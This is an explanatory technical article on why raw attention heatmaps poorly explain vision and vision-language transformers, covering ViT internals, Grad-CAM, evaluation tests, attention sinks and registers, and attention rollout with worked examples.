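# Explaining vision and vision-language transformers beyond raw attention maps, 2020 to 2021

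## How transformers read images, and what explaining them means

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a set of vectors and passes information between them using a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. By the end of 2020, transformers also classified photographs, located objects in them and answered questions about them. Attention uses weights between 0 and 1 to set how much information each vector takes from each of the others. Overlaying the weights for the parts of an image on the image itself produces a heatmap, which many people read as an explanation of the model's answer. Researchers working on text had already begun to dispute that reading, and in 2020 and 2021 others proposed alternatives to these heatmaps that trace an answer back through the whole network.

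These proposals came late in a busy period for explanation research. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, but the central papers on transformers acknowledge other funders. A grant from the Dutch research council NWO supported *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which studied language models. A European Research Council (ERC) grant supported *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), which turned to images. The same grant supported its sequel on models that combine images and text, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). The first Chefer paper appeared in December 2020, only two months after the vision transformer it explains.

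### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced that model, the vision transformer (ViT), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, changing the text transformer as little as they could. ViT cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $P \times P$ squares, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 × 224 image with a patch size of 16 gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The model puts these values in a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix $E$ to get a vector of $D$ numbers. ($D$ is also 768 in the Base version of the model, but the two need not match.) From then on, the network treats each patch exactly as a text model treats a piece of a word, and both are called tokens.

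Two additions complete the input. The model puts one extra token in front of the patches, the classification token or [CLS], whose starting vector is learned and has nothing to do with the particular image. It also adds to every token a learned vector that marks its position:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{CLS}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Without the position vectors, the network would receive an unordered set of patches. Removing them lowered accuracy only from about 64% to 61% in a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, with five training examples per category.

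After the last layer, the classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector. Any information from the image that affects the answer must pass through that vector, so explanations of a ViT start from [CLS] and work back to the patches. Using [CLS] this way is a convention inherited from text models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch vectors instead worked about as well once they had adjusted the learning rate.

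Convolutional networks, the older networks for images, have locality built in, since each unit in a layer responds to a small neighbourhood of the layer below. In a ViT, any patch can draw on any other from the first layer on, and some parts of the trained model attended to most of the image that early. This freedom means the model needs more training data. Trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, it trailed convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet and matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

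### Inside one block

A ViT is a stack of identical blocks, 12 of them in the Base model. Write $z$ for the matrix that enters a block, with one row per token and $s = N + 1$ rows in all. The block first normalises each row: it subtracts the row's mean, divides by the row's standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. This is layer normalisation, LN for short. Three learned matrices then turn every row into three shorter vectors of length $d_h$, a query, a key and a value. Stacked up, these form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and attention is the computation

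$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by its row's total, so that each row sums to 1. In the resulting $s \times s$ attention matrix $A$, row $i$ holds the weights with which token $i$ draws on every token, including itself. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$ before softmax keeps long vectors from producing huge scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would leave softmax with almost no gradient.

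Suppose a toy image has two patches, and the scaled scores in the [CLS] row are 0 for [CLS] itself, 1 for the first patch and 2 for the second. Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the values are single numbers, say 1, 4 and 2, the output for [CLS] is 0.09 × 1 + 0.24 × 4 + 0.67 × 2, or about 2.4.

Each block runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices. ViT-Base has 12 heads per block, each with vectors of length 768/12 = 64, and another learned matrix merges their outputs. Across its 12 blocks, the model computes 12 × 12 = 144 attention matrices for a single image, each with 197 × 197 entries, or about 5.6 million weights in total. A heatmap over the patches has only 196 numbers, so any method that reduces the weights to a heatmap has to discard nearly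 all of the information in them. The methods differ largely in how they do this.

What comes out of the heads (multi-head self-attention, MSA) does not replace the token's old vector. The block adds it on, and does the same with the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP):

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" are residual connections, which matter a good deal for explanation. If [CLS] in the toy example entered the block with the value 5, and the merging matrix changes nothing, it leaves the attention step with 7.4, of which 5 never went through the attention weights. The feed-forward network treats each token separately. In ViT-Base, it expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a curved function called GELU, and shrinks them back to 768. Tokens therefore exchange information only through attention,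 though much of the model's computation happens elsewhere. Unlike ReLU, a simpler function that sets every negative number to zero, GELU lets some negative values through. This causes problems for relevance propagation, a family of methods that pass shares of the output score backward through the layers.

### Three ways to combine inputs

A ViT has one kind of token. Models that answer questions about pictures have two, and researchers have joined them in different ways.

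The simplest way to combine text and image is to put everything in one sequence. In *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), an object detector first proposes regions of the image, and a convolutional network turns each region into a vector. These vectors and the question's word pieces then pass together through 12 layers of ordinary self-attention. With 10 word pieces and 36 regions, each attention matrix is 46 × 46 and holds the links among words, among regions, and between words and regions in both directions. The early mixing seems to help. On a standard test of visual question answering (VQA), the full model got 70.8% right, compared with 68.2% for a version that brought in the image only at the end.

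*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) keeps the two inputs separate for longer. Nine layers process the words and five process the detected objects, always 36 per image. Five more layers then connect the streams through co-attention, which uses the formula above but takes queries from one stream and keys and values from the other. Karim and Wildes (2023), in *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, explain that self-attention captures relations within one set of tokens, while cross-attention (another name for co-attention) captures relations between two. After each exchange, the streams return to self-attention, now over tokens that contain information from the other stream. The [CLS] token is in the language stream, so the final vector can depend on the image only through co-attention. A method that handles only self-attention therefore has no rule for the step that brings in the visual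 information.

The third design has an encoder and a decoder. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presents DETR, an object detector that first uses a convolutional network to shrink the image by a factor of 32 in each direction. An image of 800 × 1,216 pixels becomes a grid of 25 × 38 cells, and these 950 cells are the encoder's tokens. The decoder starts from 100 learned vectors, called object queries. In each decoder layer, the queries attend to one another and then to the encoded image. Each query produces either a labelled box or "no object". DETR has no [CLS] token, and an explanation has to show which cells led to detection number $j$. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder.

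Chefer and colleagues chose these three models for their 2021 paper because, between them, they cover the common kinds of attention.

### What a heatmap claims

Transformer papers included attention maps from the start. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Li and colleagues showed a head in the sixth layer of VisualBERT linking the word "walking" to the region with the man, and Carion and colleagues noted that their decoder's attention focuses on extremities such as heads and legs.

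To make a heatmap for a ViT, one takes the [CLS] row of some $s \times s$ table, drops the entry for [CLS] itself, arranges the remaining 196 numbers in the 14 × 14 grid of patches, and smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The table may be a raw attention matrix or something more elaborate, but either way the heatmap can be no finer than the patches, however smooth it looks after enlargement.

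Using a heatmap as an explanation means claiming that the model's output depended more on the bright regions than on the dark ones. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the output really depends on. Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show which feature of a bright region mattered, such as its colour or outline, or how the network combined one region with another. It also describes the model rather than the scene, so if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of the field by Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), notes that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network and that a faithful one may expose a shortcut that its users would rather not find.

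Explanation methods also differ in whether their maps depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, a class-specific method gives one map for "cat" and another for "dog". A class-agnostic method gives the same map for both, so it cannot show why the model scored one class higher than the other. Attention weights are class-agnostic because the model computes them before any class score.

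### Gradients and Grad-CAM

For convolutional networks, class-specific maps were already routine. Most of them use gradients. The gradient of a class score $y^c$ with respect to some number inside the network is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. Computing all these rates takes little compute, because the algorithm that trains networks produces them in one backward pass. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed in *Grad-CAM* that plotting the gradient at every pixel gives a map that shows fine detail but looks almost the same for every class.

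Grad-CAM, their alternative, works further up. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $F^1, F^2, \dots$, coarse grids that each respond to some pattern and still keep its rough location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map, adds the maps up with those weights, and discards what is negative:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\Big)$$

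In a simple example, one feature map has a 4 in the top left corner, where the cat is, another has a 3 in the bottom right, where the dog is, and both are zero elsewhere. For "cat", the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, so the weighted sum has 2 in the top left and −0.6 in the bottom right, and after ReLU only the cat's corner remains. For "dog", the weights are −0.3 and 0.6, and only the dog's corner remains, with a value of 1.8. The feature maps are the same for both classes, so the difference comes entirely from the weights, which are computed from gradients. Chefer and her co-authors later applied this idea to attention.

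The maps proved useful for finding faults in models. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and Grad-CAM showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Their direct evidence that the maps are faithful to the model is thinner. They covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images the rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak, though higher than the 0.220 reached by the best earlier method they tried. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of covering a whole patch.

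Grad-CAM has to be modified to work on a ViT. The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the gradient at every final patch vector is zero, which leaves no useful gradients to average. The best workaround Chefer and colleagues found was to treat the [CLS] row of the last attention layer as the feature map.

### Two tests

How can one tell whether one heatmap is better than another? Two procedures recur in this literature.

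A perturbation test removes parts of the input in order of their heatmap scores and measures how the model's accuracy changes. Positive perturbation removes the highest-scoring parts first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the map is good. Negative perturbation starts with the lowest-scoring parts, and a good map should then preserve accuracy for as long as possible. Chefer and colleagues ran both tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They summarized each run by the area under the accuracy curve (AUC), which should be low for positive perturbation and high for negative.

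In an invented example, positive perturbation removes 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the pixels. Accuracy falls to 60, 30, 15, 5 and 1% with one map, and to 70, 55, 40, 20 and 5% with another. Joining the points with straight lines and averaging over the range gives a score of about 20 for the first map and 38 for the second. The lower score means that the first map is better at identifying the pixels the model needs.

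One can order the pixels by a map for the class the model predicted or by a map for the true class. A class-specific method should do better with the true class, while a class-agnostic method produces the same map for both. For models that take both images and text, Chefer and colleagues remove tokens from one input at a time, over 10,000 randomly chosen VQA examples. Accuracy never falls to zero because the model can still guess from the other input. The remaining accuracy can be high. Tan and Bansal list a language-only baseline that answers 44.3% of VQA questions correctly without the picture, compared with 72.5% for LXMERT. Perturbation is the more direct of the two procedures because it changes the model's input, but images with holes in them are unlike anything in the training data.

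A segmentation test compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Chefer and colleagues use 4,276 outlined ImageNet images from 445 categories. They count every pixel above the map's mean as "object" and report the share of pixels classified correctly. They also report the mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the outline and the thresholded map by the total area they cover. If the outline covers 40 pixels, the thresholded map covers 50, and they share 30, the ratio is 30/60, or 0.5. A third figure, mean average precision (mAP), uses the unthresholded scores, so it does not depend on the choice of threshold. For DETR, the 2021 paper treats each detection's heatmap as a mask and scores it against the outlines in COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects.

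The outline test scores a map higher for covering the object, whether or not the model used all of it. For the boat classifier that relies on the water, a faithful map would score poorly, while a misleading map that covers the boat would score well. Chefer and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether an explanation should contain every pixel of the object or only the few places that decide the label. They leave the question open and report results on both tests.

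## Why raw attention maps mislead

A raw attention map shows the weights of a single attention layer, usually the last, with no further processing. In 2019, before vision transformers existed, language researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier predicts from that average. Weights should be easier to read as importance in this setup, since each word has only one weight and little computation follows.

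### The dispute over text classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. Neither was true in most of their tests.

They ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across all the datasets. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the film-review average rose to about 0.65.

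They then changed only the attention weights. For each text, they searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the model classified the review as negative with equal confidence both times. Shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of 0.006. However, different weights did change the prediction in hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

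The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Still, Jain and Wallace found that gradient and leave-one-out rankings correlated more strongly with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 or more on average.

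Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, without tracing those vectors back to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90% of cases neither removal changed the predicted class.

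They also removed vectors one at a time until the prediction changed, in order of either attention weight or the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Ordering by the product of each weight and its gradient often worked slightly better still, and Chefer and her co-authors later used a similar product for images. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

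Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. The adversarial weights were constructed separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a trained model could produce them. They also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On film reviews, the new model scored as well as the original, and its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. The weights Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time differed more. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two collections of news texts, a model with equal weights for all words did almost as well as one with learned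 weights. Such datasets cannot settle whether attention explains anything, because learned attention barely improves the model's results on them.

In their most telling test, they passed the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights contain real information about which words matter, the network should perform better with them. The table gives the network's F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and drop with both missed cases and false alarms.

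| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, and the adversarial weights did much worse than the original ones on every dataset except the anemia records. Learned attention is therefore not arbitrary, even where a model can reach the same predictions without it. The adversarial training also may not work on every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this training failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

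The two sides were partly testing different things. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to identify the words responsible for an output, and took the existence of an alternative set of weights as evidence that they don't. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the weaker claim that the weights contain useful information about words. They also distinguished faithful explanations, which match the model's computation, from plausible ones, which people find convincing whether or not they match it, and argued that the 2019 results don't rule out attention as a plausible explanation. Only tests with people can show whether an explanation is plausible. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran such tests on tasks where attention does correlate with importance, and concluded that attention maps were still ineffective at increasing people's trust in a model and reliance on it. A heatmap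 must be faithful to show what a model relied on, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advise caution about treating attention as faithful.

### Mixed tokens and interchangeable weights

Both critical papers suggested that the problem may start before the attention layer, in the recurrent network, which mixes information from each word into the vectors of the other words. A transformer mixes information between positions in every layer. By the last layer, the vector at a patch's position contains information from all over the image, but a raw attention map still shows that vector's weight on the patch.

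Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, a text transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, like ViT-Base. For the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they computed how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token $x_i$, as a share of its response to all of them:

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_k \rVert}$$

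A position's own token had a median share of only 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of positions responded more to another token than to their own.

Mixing does not erase a token's identity, however. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input, and it picked the right token out of the sentence 93% of the time. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so a token's own 10.7% share is far more than the under 2% it would have if all tokens contributed equally. Most of what a late position responds to still comes from other tokens.

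The same paper gives a mathematical reason for caution, which is that different attention weights can produce the same output. In the toy image with one [CLS] token and two patches, the values were 1, 4 and 2, and the weights 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 gave an output of about 2.4. The weights 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07 give exactly the same output. The first set makes the second patch nearly three times as bright as the first in the attention map, while the second set makes the first patch about six times as bright as the second. The later layers receive only the output, so the change doesn't affect them.

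A head contributes $AT$, where $A$ is the matrix of attention weights and $T$ is the matrix of value vectors after the merging matrix is applied. Adding $\tilde A$ to $A$ leaves this product unchanged if $\tilde A T = 0$. The new weights are also valid if each row of $\tilde A$ sums to zero and its entries are small enough to keep every weight positive. Because $T$ has rank at most $d_h$, the possible changes to each row span a space of at least $s - d_h - 1$ dimensions. For ViT-Base, that is 197 − 64 − 1 = 132.

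This argument, much like Jain and Wallace's, assumes that the weights can be set freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a real model has to compute them from queries and keys, so whether they are unique depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. The model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. Even so, the proof shows that a patch can have the highest weight without being the patch the output depended on most.

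As a partial remedy, Brunner and colleagues remove the part of $A$ that $T$ maps to zero and call the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaks sharply at [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage, but effective attention has no such peak.

### What the weights multiply

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained the same peak more directly. Token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ to the output at position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after the merging matrix is applied. An attention map shows only the weight. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20. The first token would be nine times as bright on the map, but the second would contribute a vector more than twenty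 times as long (2 versus 0.09).

Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. [SEP] had high weights but short vectors, so it contributed little. The rank correlation between its weights and vector lengths was −0.69. The weights in a row must sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and putting a large weight on a short vector satisfies this constraint while adding almost nothing. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06 and vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, so the weights are not badly wrong for most tokens. They mislead most where a few tokens have large weights but contribute little, and those tokens stand out on a heatmap.

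Multiplying attention weights by vector lengths is a clear improvement but still incomplete, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long contribution may have no effect on the class score.

### Heads, classes and the rest of the block

To get one number per patch, people usually average the attention weights across the heads of the last layer. If one head puts a weight of 0.8 on a cat and 0.1 on a dog, and another does the reverse, the average is 0.45 for each, which matches neither head. The average also counts every head equally, although Brunner and colleagues cite work by Voita, Michel and others showing that only a few of BERT's heads have a relevant effect on its output.

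Attention weights are class-agnostic, whether or not they are averaged. Swapping the "cat" and "dog" rows of the final classifier would exchange the model's cat and dog predictions without changing any attention weights.

Models that answer questions also take the question as input, so their attention maps can vary with what is asked, but often they hardly do. *SAGE* (2026) compares the attention of a vision-language model under three different prompts. In the early and final layers, attention falls on nearly the same parts of the image each time, and it changes much with the prompt only in the middle layers. The last layer, which people usually use, would be a poor choice for such a model.

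The map also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which change what the next attention layer receives. In ViT-Base, they hold about two thirds of the weights in each block (4.7 million, versus 2.4 million for attention). *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the brightest spots in some attention maps to fewer than ten feed-forward neurons, a source that the maps themselves don't show.

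### Where raw maps work best

Despite these problems, raw attention maps of images are surprisingly good for one family of models. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained ViTs without labels using a method they called DINO. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photograph, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Although the training data doesn't mark objects, the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer follows their outlines.

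*Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) summarises results showing that masks made by thresholding DINO's attention had an intersection-over-union of 45.9% with the true outlines, compared with 27.3% for a ViT trained with labels on the same data. Different heads also covered different parts of the scene, so Caron and colleagues showed them separately.

*Teaching Matters* (2022) reports overlap comparable to DINO's for three other ways of training without labels. It reports much worse maps in the late layers of a model trained with labels and of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. These figures are for the best head in each layer, and choosing that head requires the true outlines, so someone with a new image and no outline should expect lower overlap.

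These results are good evidence that attention can locate objects. They are weaker evidence that attention explains a model's predictions, because attention can cover an object without the model using it to make a prediction. A DINO model has no classes until someone adds a classifier, and models trained with labels, which already have one, are among those with worse maps.

### Bright spots in empty background

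DINO's clean maps turned out to be unusual even among models trained without labels. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINO's successor DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), and DeiT-III (a ViT trained with labels). The spots were often in plain background, such as an empty sky.

In the largest DINOv2 model, the spots coincided with tokens whose final vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens made up about 2% of the total and corresponded to patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

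To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. They could recover a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm one. High-norm tokens were better for recognising the content of the whole image. In a test of distinguishing aircraft models, one high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. They concluded that the network learns to reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot in the sky doesn't mean that the sky mattered. This reuse is an extreme case of the mixing that Brunner and colleagues measured, and it affects the patches that the map makes most prominent.

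Other researchers call such positions attention sinks and disagree about what they do. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines a sink as a position that receives a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ from every token in some set. This definition doesn't specify whether the sink passes information on or suppresses it. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) includes the view that the large values act as a bias, a nearly constant term that the network needs regardless of the image.

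Darcet and colleagues gave the network another place to store the information by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. Models retrained with registers no longer had the high-norm patches. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though they generally used four. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. An algorithm that locates objects from the model's features succeeded on 55.4% of a standard set of photographs, up from 35.3% without registers. With OpenCLIP, the same algorithm did slightly worse with registers than without them.

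Registers remove misleading spots from the attention map, but the cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful. [CLS] can still take information from the registers, which got it from the patches, and the heatmap cannot show this path.

Retraining a large model is expensive, and Jiang and colleagues found a way to avoid it. In OpenCLIP, the long vectors appeared right after the feed-forward network of the sixth layer, where the same few neurons were highly active at every affected patch. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and set it to zero everywhere else. This let them move the bright spots, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart. Moving them to an extra blank token cleaned up the map and left ImageNet accuracy essentially unchanged. Deleting the activations made accuracy drop by about 20%, so the model needs them somewhere, but not in any particular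 part of the picture.

Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that an attention map can change a great deal while the predictions barely change. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports the same for vision-language models with full attention, where removing a sink from the image changed the map but hardly affected the answers. The freed attention went to a sink in the text, not to the object in question.

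*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments behind the storage account on more models. It confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model and, for the DINOv2 family, that registers clean up the maps without lowering accuracy. But it also found high-norm tokens in small models, and OpenCLIP-Base had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-Huge. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, an attention map could have a dominant bright spot where the vector was not unusually long, so looking for long vectors does not catch every artifact.

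The account fits other architectures less well. PVT, a transformer that reduces the resolution of the image in stages, also has high-norm tokens. In the version that Baxevanakis and colleagues tested, however, the position of these tokens could be predicted perfectly from their contents, and they were worse than ordinary tokens for classification (63.5% against 69.3%). Baxevanakis and colleagues leave open what causes high-norm tokens.

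Registers may not fully solve the problem, even for DINO's successors. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed several models white noise, which has no spatial structure. The last layer's keys in DINOv2 and DINOv3 formed regular patterns across the patches, while those in DINO showed only a faint gradient. On real photographs, the directions behind these patterns accounted for most of the variation between patches, and scaling them down raised the Base version of DINOv3 from 42.5% to 68.1% on a test of locating objects. Lin and colleagues traced the effect to a part of training that the original DINO lacks, in which the model predicts the features of hidden patches. They compared patches by their keys and did not study attention maps as explanations, but attention scores are products of queries and keys, so the same patterns could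 well affect the maps.

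## Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to correct for the mixing of information between tokens by tracing the attention weights of every layer back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, along with attention flow, which treats the same weights as capacities in a flow network. Rollout needs only the attention weights from one run of the model, not gradients or retraining.

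Averaging the weights over the layers would be even simpler. Chefer and colleagues object that averaging blurs the signal and ignores the layers' different roles, since tokens accumulate more context at each attention layer.

### The calculation

For each layer, one first averages the attention matrices of all the heads into a single matrix $W$. The next step accounts for the residual connection. If attention did nothing except mix the token vectors $V$ according to $W$, the output of the attention step would be $V + WV = (I + W)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of $I + W$ sum to 2, and dividing by 2 turns them back into shares:

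$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout multiplies these adjusted matrices together, from the last layer down to the first:

$$R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ estimates how much each input token contributed to the final vector at position $i$. For a ViT, the heatmap consists of the patch entries of the [CLS] row, arranged in the patch grid. Only this row is needed, so the computation can start with the [CLS] row of the last layer and multiply it by one matrix at a time. For ViT-Base, this takes fewer than half a million multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the model.

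The matrix product adds up every path that information could have taken. With two layers, the entry for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik}A^{(1)}_{kj}$$

Each term corresponds to a path from $i$ to $j$ through some token $k$, and its value is the product of the two weights on that path. Each further layer adds another token to the path. ViT-Base has $197^{11}$, or about $10^{25}$, paths from [CLS] to each patch, and the matrix product sums them all without listing them. Because the rows of each $A$ sum to 1, the rows of $R$ do too.

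### A two-layer example

Take a network with three tokens: [CLS], a and b. In the first layer, the averaged attention weights and their adjusted version are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, the [CLS] row is (0, 0.8, 0.2), which becomes (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) after the adjustment. A raw attention map of this layer favours a over b by 0.8 to 0.2. The paths give a different answer:

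| Path from [CLS] | Share reaching a | Share reaching b |
|---|---|---|
| Through [CLS] | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Through a | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Through b | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Total | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The remaining 0.30 goes back to [CLS], so the rollout row is (0.30, 0.34, 0.36) and b scores slightly higher than a. In the first layer, position a put 80% of its attention on b, so part of what [CLS] later takes from position a originally came from b. Averaging the two layers' [CLS] rows would leave out this indirect contribution and still put a ahead, by 0.6 to 0.3.

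### The original tests on text

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads each, to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The model got 96% of cases right.

They then compared the attention-based scores for [CLS] with two other measures of importance on 2,000 test sentences. For the first, blank-out, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The second was the gradient with respect to each input token. The table gives the average rank correlation.

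| Compared with | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | Raw attention | 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Gradients | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
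| Gradients | Flow | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

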